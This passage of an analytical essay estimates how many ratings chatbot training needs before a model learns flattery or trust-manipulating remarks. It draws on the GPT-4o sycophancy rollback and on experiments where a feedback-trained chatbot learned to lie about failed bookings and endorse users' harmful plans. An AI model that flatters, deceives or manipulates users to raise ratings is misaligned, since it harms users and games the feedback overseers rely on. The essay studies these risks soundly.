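In the one-logit model, that limit becomes 2δ/σ², which is 0.125 for a lift of 0.01. (The factor differs because a model with two options has two parameters, which move apart at twice the speed.) The drift and the variance both contain the factor p(1 − p), so a small p slows both down without changing the odds between them. A standard result for random walks with a steady drift then gives the chance that bad luck ever cuts the odds of praise to half their starting value:

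chance of halving = 2^(−2δ/(ησ²))

At a learning rate of 0.125, the chance of halving is one half. On drift alone, the habit would grow from 5 to 50 per cent in only about 20,000 conversations, but it could shrink first, and on unlucky runs it takes very long to recover. At a quarter of that rate, the chance is one in 16 and the growth takes about 80,000 conversations. For the growth to take the 135,000 conversations given in the table, the learning rate would have to be about 0.018, and the chance of halving would then be below 1 per cent. Noise makes the average run somewhat slower than drift alone. The formula for N assumes a constant p and does not model growth, but it gives about the right number of conversations for a habit to take hold reliably.

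Proofs for ordinary updates, made one conversation at a time, rely on smaller learning rates. For ratings between 0 and 1, Jia and Ouyang's guarantee holds at a learning rate of Δ/(2d). In the one-logit model with a lift of 0.01, that rate is 0.005, and growth from 5 to 50 per cent takes about 500,000 conversations. A careful developer could rely on this figure, but learning might take fewer conversations, because their condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

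### A slow start for rare habits

When p starts low, it grows more slowly than the formula for N alone would suggest. The logit drifts at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), and a given change in the logit changes p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so p grows at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]². Rad and colleagues derive this law for GRPO, ignoring the randomness of sampling, and compare it to natural selection, in which types that do better than average become more common.

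At 5 per cent, [p(1 − p)]² is about 0.0023, and at one in a thousand it is about 0.000001. With the lift of 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.018, a habit that starts at one in a thousand takes about 5.5 million conversations to reach 50 per cent. It takes the first 2.7 million to reach two in a thousand, and only the last 135,000 to go from 5 to 50 per cent. A developer who checked the chatbot after 2.7 million conversations would see almost no change and might conclude that ratings don't teach the habit.

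Rad and colleagues also point out that a behaviour that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Language models give almost every sentence some tiny probability, so zero is rare, but a starting probability of one in a billion has the same effect in any realistic amount of training. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that, after t steps, the learner's average shortfall from the best option is below a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The bound is also inversely proportional to the average of c², where c is the lowest probability that the best option has during training, so it is 2,500 times looser if c is 0.001 instead of 0.05. Learning may be faster than this upper bound implies, but the bound fits the law of growth.

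If GRPO compares eight conversations at a time and the habit occurs in one conversation in a thousand, 99.2 per cent of the groups contain no example of it. Those groups contribute exactly zero to the update of its logit, because the scores minus the group average add up to zero. Most of the remaining groups contain a single example. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning tasks that the model almost never solves, where the part of the update that comes from successes depends on very few samples, often one, and has a low signal-to-noise ratio. The formula for N already accounts for this through p, so it isn't a further obstacle.

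### Shared parameters

A real language model has billions of weights, and the logit for its habit of praising depends on many of them. Training on every other choice the model makes in a conversation changes some of the same weights.

Researchers often measure the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole update. *SocialRL*, for instance, divides the squared length of the average update by the total variance across all parameters. This ratio can be very low even when a particular habit is easy to learn. If a million other parameters each carried as much noise as the habit's own, the total variance would be about a million times larger, but the habit would develop at the same speed as long as those parameters didn't affect it. A habit of praise, for example, is slowed by noise in the one direction in weight space that makes praise more or less likely.

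Other choices do push the weights partly along that direction. Suppose a conversation contains 1,000 other choices, each as noisy as the choice to praise, and each one's gradient has an overlap of 0.03 with the gradient for praise, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Each choice adds 0.03² times the praise habit's own variance, and together they add 0.9 times that variance, so N would nearly double. An overlap of 0.1 would multiply N by 11. No experiment described so far measured this overlap for influence behaviours, so the figures in the table are uncertain by perhaps an order of magnitude.

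*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) measured the signal-to-noise ratio of gradients in actual training, using a language model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and eight answers to each mathematics problem. For GRPO, the ratio on four sets of problems ranged from −12.0 to −16.8, on what appears to be a logarithmic scale, so the noise was far larger than the signal. Reinforcement learning still makes models better at mathematics, so a low ratio in one update doesn't mean that training fails. The measurement concerns the model's outputs, not its weights, and eight answers are few. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) warn that an accurate estimate often takes a prohibitively large number of attempts and that smaller samples can mislead.

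The learner also needs fewer conversations when a habit is shared across topics. The one-logit model assumes that praise in a chat about cooking and praise in a chat about a business plan are the same habit, so ratings from both count towards N. If praise were a separate, unrelated habit in each of 50 equally common topics, the total would be 50 times larger, about 6.7 million conversations for a lift of 0.01. Language models do generalise from one topic to others, but how completely they do so for flattery has to be measured.

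Training can make a habit more common even if the habit has no lift of its own, through a positive overlap with one that does. Suppose the trust-building remark has an overlap of 0.1 with a generally friendly tone, both start out equally common, and the tone has a lift of 0.13, the same as sustained flattery. Training on the tone then raises the remark's frequency as if its lift were 0.013 higher, which is more than its own lift of 0.008. If the overlap were −0.1, the remark would behave as if its lift were −0.005 and become rarer, although it raises ratings. A strong incentive can thus outweigh a weak one whose gradient points the other way, even where the influence doesn't require a worse answer.

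### Many behaviours at once

Some behaviours exclude each other. A reply has only one opening sentence, which may be a compliment, a direct answer or a polite phrase. Rad and colleagues find that when several options are equally good, the one that starts out most common ends up with all the probability. If a compliment and a remark like "Great question" raise ratings equally, and the remark starts out more common, their model predicts that the remark will replace the compliment. The chatbot would still flatter its users, but in only one of these two ways.

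Noise makes the outcome less predictable. Lattimore constructs a case with two nearly tied good options and many bad ones. While the policy gradient quickly moves away from the bad options, the two good ones gain probability at different speeds by chance. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of them has nearly all the probability by the time the bad options are gone. It is often the slightly worse one, and training then has to recover. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of the order of the square of the gap between the two good options. In units of the rating's noise, a lift of 0.01 is a gap of 0.025, and its square is about 0.0006, which is 40 times smaller than the limit with only two options.

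The same thing could happen to praise. An untrained chatbot gives some poor answers and some good ones, with or without a compliment. Training quickly removes the poor answers because the differences in quality are large, but which kind of good answer remains could be a matter of chance. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a guarantee for ordinary step-by-step updates that has the same feature. The permitted learning rate is proportional to the square of the smallest gap, divided by the largest gap. He calls this requirement "disappointing", and it gives reason to think that a small lift may go unlearned next to large differences in quality.

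The result assumes that each option has its own parameter, as if the model chose whole replies from a list. A language model writes word by word and can add a compliment to any advice, so training can improve the advice without forcing an early choice about the compliment. Chatbots probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Chance can also push the model either toward flattery or away from it, so a sceptic can conclude that training on ratings is unreliable at picking up small lifts, but not that the resulting chatbot will be free of flattery.

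### Noise that changes during training

The formula uses one value of p, but p changes as the chatbot learns, and the strength of the signal changes with it. Learning therefore speeds up in the middle and slows down at the end. With a lift of 0.01, N is 135,000 when the chatbot praises 5 per cent of users and 26,000 when it praises half of them. It rises to 135,000 again at 95 per cent and reaches 6.4 million at 99.9 per cent.

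Han and Yang find the same pattern in simple control problems, such as pushing an object towards a target, for which they calculate the ratio of noise to signal exactly. The policy chooses actions at random around a preferred value. As training improves the policy, it reduces this randomness, and the ratio typically rises, in some cases without limit. Plain gradient descent with the exact gradient approached the best policy smoothly, while methods that used sampled gradients began to oscillate near it. In one experiment, a single inaccurate step near the best policy made the policy collapse. A larger batch delayed the collapse, and using the exact gradient prevented it. They saw similar fluctuations with small neural networks on an inverted pendulum and two simulated walking robots, but they did not test language models.

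Noise at the end of training can make a habit of influencing users hard to unlearn. Suppose that users come to dislike constant praise, so that its lift changes from +0.01 to −0.01. If the chatbot already praises 999 users in 1,000, it rarely produces an unflattering reply for comparison, and it would take 6.4 million conversations for ratings to show the reversal clearly. The chatbot could therefore need many times more conversations to lose the habit than the 135,000 it took to acquire it. Developers often add a small reward for variety (an *entropy bonus*), which Han and Yang discuss as a way to keep the randomness from vanishing. This would make an entrenched habit easier to unlearn, but it would also keep a rare one from dying out.

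The ratio in Han and Yang's systems also depends on the length of the task. As the task gets longer, the variance of the update stays bounded in a stable system, where the effects of an early disturbance fade, but increases exponentially in an unstable one, where those effects grow. Conversations may differ similarly. An odd remark in turn 2 of a chat about a recipe may be forgotten by turn 4, whereas in a quarrel it may affect everything after it. The rule that N grows by a factor of T when one turn in T matters suits the recipe chat better than the quarrel.

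Signal can also disappear because the ratings stop varying. If every conversation in a group gets the same score, each score equals the average and the update is zero. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to train models on mathematics faster. It reports that a small model failed all 50 attempts at about 34 per cent of 1,000 problems, and a larger one at about 26 per cent, so those problems taught the models nothing. It also derives an upper limit on the squared signal-to-noise ratio that falls to zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent. The preprint carries a notice, dated September 2025, of an issue under investigation that may change its results, but the update is zero when all scores are equal, whatever the investigation finds.

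A popular chatbot may come close to that case. If 95 per cent of ratings are positive, all eight conversations in a group get a thumbs up 66 per cent of the time. Ratings are also less noisy when nearly all are positive, so the effect on N depends on how the lift changes. Suppose praise raises the odds of a thumbs up by about 6 per cent. If 80 per cent of ratings are positive, the lift is 0.01 and N is 135,000. If 95 per cent are positive, the lift is only 0.003 and N is about 450,000. A well-liked chatbot learns more slowly from thumbs than one that often disappoints its users, and that includes learning to give good answers.

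The one-logit model leaves out a penalty that developers add, which grows as the chatbot moves away from its starting point. If the lift is small enough, this penalty can stop the habit from growing, however many conversations there are. Without the penalty, whether a company can reach N depends on how many ratings it collects and on whether it uses each rating once or fits a reward model to all of them.

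## Reward models, existing habits and product tests

Companies that build chatbots fit a model to their ratings and use it repeatedly, start from a chatbot that already flatters people, and compare finished versions on live users before choosing one to release. The estimates of N leave out all three, because they assume that a developer uses each rating for one update and then discards it, and that a habit can spread only through those updates.

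### Reusing ratings through a reward model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual way to fit a reward model to people's judgments (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply y a score r(y), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

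probability that the rater prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model's weights until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the data are star or thumb ratings, the model can predict the rating directly. The chatbot then writes new replies, and their predicted scores replace R in the policy gradient. Scoring takes only computing time, so the developer can train on millions of replies that no person reads.

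The reward model still learns about praise from the ratings, so it takes about as many ratings as before to tell whether praise helps: 135,000 with a lift of 0.01 and praise in 5 per cent of the rated conversations. Once the reward model has correctly learned that praise helps, the habit can grow for as long as training continues without any more ratings. In the one-logit model, a habit that started at one in a thousand took 5.5 million conversations to reach half of all chats. With a reward model, 5.5 million machine-scored replies can take the place of those conversations.

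The developer also chooses what the raters see. If half of the rated replies contain praise, 26,000 ratings are enough, instead of 135,000. Comparisons can reduce the number further, because the same person judges two answers to the same message, so that person's mood and the difficulty of the question largely cancel out. If the only remaining noise were the difference in quality between answers, with the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier, about 5,000 comparisons between a reply with praise and one without would be enough. Real raters also hesitate and make mistakes, so the true number is higher.

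A reward model also shares evidence between prompts. Compliments about a cake and a business plan use similar words, so a rating of one changes the predicted score of the other. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to need the full 50-fold increase in N that learning praise separately in each of 50 topics would require.

Reuse has a drawback when ratings are scarce. With only 8,400 ratings, the estimated lift has a standard error of 0.02, twice the true lift, and it has the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time. In the direct method, later conversations would correct such an error. A fixed reward model repeats it for every reply it scores, turning noise in the ratings into a consistent bias, so training steadily pushes the chatbot away from praise or pushes it towards praise much too strongly.

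### How far the reward can push

Shapira and colleagues use a standard result for what training converges to under the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(βr)

where r is the reward and β sets how hard training optimises it. If praise adds δ to the reward of any reply, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(βδ) and then stops.

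At β = 5, a reply that is one standard deviation (0.2) better in quality becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to an average one. A lift of 0.01 raises praise from 5 per cent of conversations to 5.2 per cent, and a lift of 0.13, the figure for flattery throughout a conversation, raises it to 9 per cent. At β = 50, the same lifts raise praise to 8 and 97 per cent. A developer who optimises gently therefore gets almost no change from a tiny lift. For small lifts, this supports the sceptic better than noisy ratings do, because training the reward model on more ratings does not weaken it.

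The limit applies to one round of training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT by first teaching a model to imitate ideal replies "written by humans or existing models", then applying reinforcement learning (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). If the previous version of ChatGPT writes those replies, each round can start about where the last one ended. Five rounds at β = 50 would then raise a habit with a lift of 0.01 from 5 per cent to 39 per cent.

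Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took questions with known answers and added a mistaken opinion from the user, such as a tentative belief that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies supporting the user and 64 correcting the mistake. They then scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

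The researchers then drew several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the chosen answer agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and correct it more often on the others. The instructions may also have changed the style of the replies, so some of the measured preference could be for style. The theoretical part of the paper assumes unlimited comparisons, so it describes what a reward model would learn after the noise had averaged out.

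Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models learn more agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person holds any misconception the prompt contains. They did not test this. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings teaches a chatbot more flattery than training on the choices of paid raters who read other people's chats.

### Effects that come after the scored reply

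In its account, OpenAI describes giving the model a prompt, rating the reply and making highly rated replies more likely. A reward model used this way can learn that praise earns a higher score. It has trouble crediting a remark whose benefit comes later, such as telling the baker in turn 2 that his advisers won't understand his vision. A rater judging that reply sees only the remark, before the baker's trust has had any effect. The benefit appears in turn 12, when he likes an ordinary answer more than he otherwise would. If the reward model compares two possible answers at turn 12, both follow the remark, so its effect cancels out and no credit goes to either answer or back to the remark in turn 2.

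Scoring single replies therefore protects users better than noise does from influence that works through their state, but only if the developer chooses to score that way. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict the end-of-chat rating from the conversation up to any point, much as the persuasion reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a person's eventual change of opinion. Like a critic, such a model can credit the remark in turn 2.

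A reward model can score any number of replies to the company's stored conversations, but it can't produce the baker's answer to a new reply. To train on whole new conversations, the developer needs live users or a second language model that plays the user. If a language model plays the user, the chatbot learns to influence the simulated user.

### Habits that exist before any ratings

The number of conversations needed depends strongly on the starting frequency p, and p is high for flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. A *base* model has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches it to imitate example replies, and *preference training* uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained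 with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues used three tests of *sycophancy*. The first measures how often the model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third measures how often its replies to requests for personal advice validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing. The table gives the rates in per cent.

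| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
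| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, during training on checkable tasks, which used no preferences. Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice of example replies matters more than the preference stage.

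Other measurements gave different results. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the same OLMo 3 model on multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly. When challenged, for example by being told to admit its mistake, the model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent after it. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly, as it did in the study by Yang and colleagues.

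The tests differ in how forcefully they challenge the model. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with a citation, and OLMo 3 already gave way 60 per cent of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues used a single challenge, which left more room for that rate to rise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the conflict in this literature to counting changed answers, because the count combines how strongly the user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models seldom gave up a correct answer under a bare challenge, while trained models did so more often.

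Neither OLMo 3 nor Tülu 3 learned from ratings by users. Language models wrote the replies in their preference pairs, and in most cases either another model judged the pairs or the developer assumed that the stronger model's reply was better. About half of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs paired a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies in this half of the data, the trained model's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The closest evidence on human feedback comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning on a reward model than after supervised fine-tuning.

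Blank and colleagues' data contained almost no examples of the behaviour that training produced. Only 4 per cent of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found none in which the preferred reply gave way to a user who was wrong. The chatbot learned the habit from small, consistent differences in single replies and then showed it across turns. A developer who scores replies one at a time can therefore change how the chatbot behaves later in a conversation. In this case, however, the habit came from the model that wrote the preferred replies, and no user had rewarded it.

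At the frequencies in these tests, a slow start is not an obstacle. With a lift of 0.01, N is about 27,000 at a starting frequency of 61 per cent and about 61,000 at 12 per cent. These rates come from prompts designed to invite agreement, which are less common in ordinary chats. Human evaluators for Surge AI, a data vendor, marked sycophancy problems in 9 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, and in 2 per cent for its successor, GPT-5. N would be about 78,000 at 9 per cent and 330,000 at 2 per cent.

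Chatbots can also persuade before any training on ratings, since the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments changed people's opinions when told to. But p measures how often a chatbot does this without being told. None of these tests measures how often a chatbot not yet trained on ratings undermines a user's trust in other advisers, and the guess of 5 per cent may be far too high.

### Choosing between whole versions

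Before releasing an update, a company can run an *A/B test*, in which it gives one version of its chatbot to some users and another version to others, then compares the results. The test needs no credit assignment, because nobody has to know which reply raised the score. The new version's average score includes the effects of everything it does differently, in any turn.

Suppose a new version raises the share of positive ratings by half a percentage point (0.005), and the standard deviation of the ratings, σ, is 0.4. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes 2 × 2² × 0.4² / 0.005², or about 51,000, rated conversations per version. If users rate one conversation in 50, each version needs about 2.6 million conversations in total. The test needs more if the same people rate many conversations, because ratings from one person tend to be correlated.

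The company can also count return visits, which need no rating. If half of all users come back the next day, detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million users per version. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so each group would be 0.4 per cent of them.

Choosing between chatbot versions by return visits can reward effects on user state that a conversation-level reward misses. A month-long test will favour a version that makes its users a little more attached to it every day. It will equally favour a version that people return to because it answers well, since the test doesn't measure why they return.

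Version tests are much weaker than training in one respect, because they can only choose among versions that already exist. Suppose a company tests five versions whose average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.006 due to quality and 0.002 due to influence. On average, picking the highest-scoring version raises quality by about 1.1 of its standard deviations and influence by about 0.37 of its own. Quality rises more, as expected from premise 3, but influence rises too. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Five such rounds would add about 1.8 standard deviations of influence if each set of candidates built on the last winner and varied as much as the one before.

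### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. A small change in how the signals are weighted can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose flattery raises the thumbs signal by 0.13 and lowers the primary signal by 0.02. If thumbs carry a tenth of the total weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.005, and training removes the habit. If they carry a fifth, flattery raises the total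 reward by 0.01, and training strengthens it.

The checks before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and chose the users' positive signals over the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

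*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail about the tests. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its validation.

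The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The reporting supports OpenAI's explanation of the cause, since the teams that investigated concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

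The episode is good evidence that feedback from real users can make a direct appeal more common at commercial scale. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a version trained without the thumbs. It also does not show that conversation-level ratings are enough, since OpenAI describes the thumbs as feedback on single responses.

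This evidence leaves open whether ratings can teach a chatbot to influence users by changing their state. Encouraging a user's anger changes the user, but a reply that takes the user's side can earn an immediate thumbs up, so the ratings would have taught the chatbot to do this even if the anger had vanished by the next message. The higher rate of return is more suggestive, because users came back after the conversation had ended. They may have become attached to the chatbot or trusted it more, or they may have enjoyed the flattery and wanted more of it. A company could separate these explanations by giving half of a test group the flattering version for some weeks, then giving everyone the same plain version. If the first half still returned more often and rated the plain replies higher, the flattery would have left a lasting change.

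OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would penalise flattery that users tire of, but it would also reward any lasting attachment that keeps them satisfied. It could therefore strengthen the incentive to influence people through user state.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI returned to was also sycophantic, but the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company that compares whole versions accepts or rejects all of a version's habits together. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily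 users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### The supply of ratings

Whether a company could meet the larger estimates of N depends on who supplies the ratings. If 40 paid raters each read and score 20 whole conversations a day, they produce 800 ratings a day. Ratings from users arrive much faster. Not Diamond's *1.5 million human preference arena rankings on LLM responses* covers two months of late 2024, when users of one chat app compared replies to about 1.6 million prompts. About half of the comparisons ended in a tie. Caoui, of the University of Toronto, writes that by mid-2025 people were exchanging billions of messages a day with services of this kind.

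If a large service handles a billion messages a day, at 20 per conversation, and users rate one conversation in 500, it collects 100,000 ratings a day. The table compares both sources of ratings with the numbers needed, assuming a starting frequency of 5 per cent unless stated otherwise and 250 working days in a year of paid rating.

| What the ratings have to reveal | Ratings needed | 40 paid raters | Users of a large service |
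| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery throughout a conversation, lift 0.13 | 800 | 1 day | 12 minutes |
| Compliments decided turn by turn, lift 0.012 each | 7,800 | 10 days | 2 hours |
| One compliment per conversation, lift 0.012 | 94,000 | 6 months | 1 day |
| Difference of 0.005 between two versions | 102,000 | 6 months | 1 day |
| Trust-building remark, lift 0.008, one decision per conversation | 210,000 | 1 year | 2 days |
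| The same remark, if it works in only one turn of 12 | 2.5 million | 13 years | 25 days |
| The same, starting at one in 1,000 | 120 million | 600 years | 3 years |

For a developer that relies on paid raters, premise 4 holds for influence through user state but fails for sustained flattery. For a large service that trains on its users' ratings, it holds only for rare behaviour. Three years is also a long time for a chatbot that changes every few months, because the older ratings apply to replies it has since replaced.

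The 25-day figure for the trust-building remark assumes that the company uses the final rating to score every reply in the conversation. If it scores each reply separately, as OpenAI describes, the remark gets no credit for the trust it creates, however long the company collects ratings.

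## Experiments that train models on user feedback

Only training can show whether a model actually learns a behaviour from the number of ratings that calculations say is enough. In the most thorough experiment so far, by Williams and colleagues, a small safety-trained chatbot learned within a few rounds to lie to its users and encourage their harmful plans. Language models played the users, so how much the result counts against the sceptic depends on how noisy their ratings were and how strongly they reacted to the chatbot.

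### Four simulated services

The experiments used four environments. In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot can hide a failed booking. In *action-advice*, an unsure user asks whether to try something risky. In *therapy-talk*, a user who is tempted to gamble, steal or relapse confides in a therapy chatbot. In *political-questions*, a user reveals their own opinion while asking for the chatbot's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the opening messages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, served as the chatbot, and a second copy rated its replies as the user would. The researchers found this copy too unrealistic for action-advice and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there instead.

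Each training round starts with a new sample of opening messages and one conversation for each. The program ranks the conversations by score, labels the best sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down, and discards the rest. One pass of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization over these examples produces the model for the next round. Training continues until the score stops rising, and the researchers then test the model from the round with the highest score.

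The table lists the environments. The conversations per round are calculated from the published settings, on a reading explained below.

| Environment | Topics | Chatbot replies per conversation | Opening messages | Conversations per round | Behaviour learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-talk | 12, each with two kinds of user | 1 | 76,800 | up to 3,840 | Encourages harmful wishes |
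| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2 | 12,800 | 640 | Lies about the booking or talks the user out of it |
| Action-advice | 8 | 2 | 25,600 | 1,280 | Leaves out the drawbacks of a risky choice |
| Political-questions | 4 | 1 | 12,800 | 640 | Agrees with any political view |

The behaviour grew more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asks if she can sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot praises the plan and tells her she is only borrowing against her future winnings. The political chatbot flattered its users from the start and by the end agreed with even the most extreme ones. Google's Gemma-2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion weights) also became much more harmful, although the researchers had tuned the training less carefully for them.

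### How many conversations this took

The settings limited the amount of data in each run. The researchers sampled 160 opening messages per environment in each round. This number appears to apply to each topic separately, since each topic has its own store of 3,200 messages for each kind of user. No message came up twice in a run, so a run can have had at most 20 rounds. For booking-assistance or political-questions, that makes 640 conversations per round and at most 12,800 in a run. If the 160 covered a whole environment, both totals would be smaller.

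If scores follow a bell curve, conversations in the top sixteenth score on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and those in the bottom sixteenth score equally far below it, so a habit that raises scores is much more common in the top group. Comparing only these two groups discards seven conversations in eight but keeps about half of the information in the full set, so it needs about twice as many conversations as the policy gradient.

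With that doubling and a starting frequency of 5 per cent, a model would need about 1,650 conversations to learn sustained flattery, which raises real ratings by about a third of a standard deviation. It would need 194,000 to learn to give a single compliment, which raises ratings by 0.03 standard deviations, and 433,000 to learn the trust-building remark, which raises them by 0.02. The number needed for the compliment is 15 times the 12,800 conversations that a booking run could contain. At this starting frequency, the smallest lift that a model can reliably learn from 12,800 conversations is about 0.12 standard deviations.

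Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour after far fewer conversations than that. If "a few" rounds means five, the booking chatbot learned to lie from 3,200 conversations. A habit with a starting frequency of 5 per cent would need a lift of at least 0.23 standard deviations to be learned that fast, and a rarer one would need more. This speed therefore fits the formula for N if the simulated users reacted strongly. Runs of this size were too short to show whether ratings can teach habits with lifts ten times smaller.

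### What the simulated ratings leave out

The simulated users reacted strongly because the researchers specified their preferences. In the instruction for rating a chat about overspending, a gameable user, meaning one who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback, wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In the instruction for booking assistance, the user dislikes errors. Most of the increase in ratings comes from these descriptions, but for real people the increase has to be measured.

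The ratings also contain no random scatter, because the program averages the whole numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the rating model gives each one. If the model puts 50 per cent on 8, 30 per cent on 7 and 20 per cent on 9, the reply scores 7.9 every time. A real user with the same tendencies would give a 7, an 8 or a 9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Williams and colleagues regard the average as a "ground truth reward" that a developer could measure noisily from many users. They used it because the models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as people do.

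Some noise remains because the program compares conversations that began with different opening messages, so a conversation with a hard-to-please user can land in the bottom sixteenth however good the reply was. But the researchers did not vary this noise, and no one in the experiment rated a conversation for reasons unrelated to the text, unlike the baking customer who left three stars because of a broken link.

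The four environments test premise 1, that a single score gives little information about individual turns, less strongly than the setup suggests. Their conversations are too short to make assigning credit difficult, since two environments have one chatbot reply to credit and the other two have two. Although the rating model scores every reply, the program combines those scores into one number per conversation and uses every chatbot reply in a winning conversation as a good example. Credit is therefore shared among replies as it would be with one rating at the end.

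In one appendix, the paper describes the combined number as the sum of the scores, and in another as their average. The difference matters when a user can leave early, as some simulated users could. Every score is at least 1, so any extra reply raises the sum, which rewards the chatbot for keeping the user talking. An average doesn't rise just because there are more replies.

### From mild replies to extreme ones

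With lifts this large, the main obstacle is the rarity of the behaviour. If the lift is twice the noise, a term that the formula for N neglects starts to matter, and N comes to about 5/p, enough conversations for the behaviour to appear about five times. A lie that the chatbot tells once in 1,000 conversations would need 5,000 conversations, or eight rounds of booking-assistance. Outright praise for relapsing into drug use was presumably much rarer than one in 1,000 in a safety-trained model, yet it became common.

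A likely explanation is that the chatbot learned the behaviour in small steps. In the one-logit model, a habit is either present or absent, but agreement comes in degrees, and some replies in any sample are a little warmer towards the user's plan than others. Williams and colleagues suggest that their method is good at finding subtle changes to harmless replies that raise the score.

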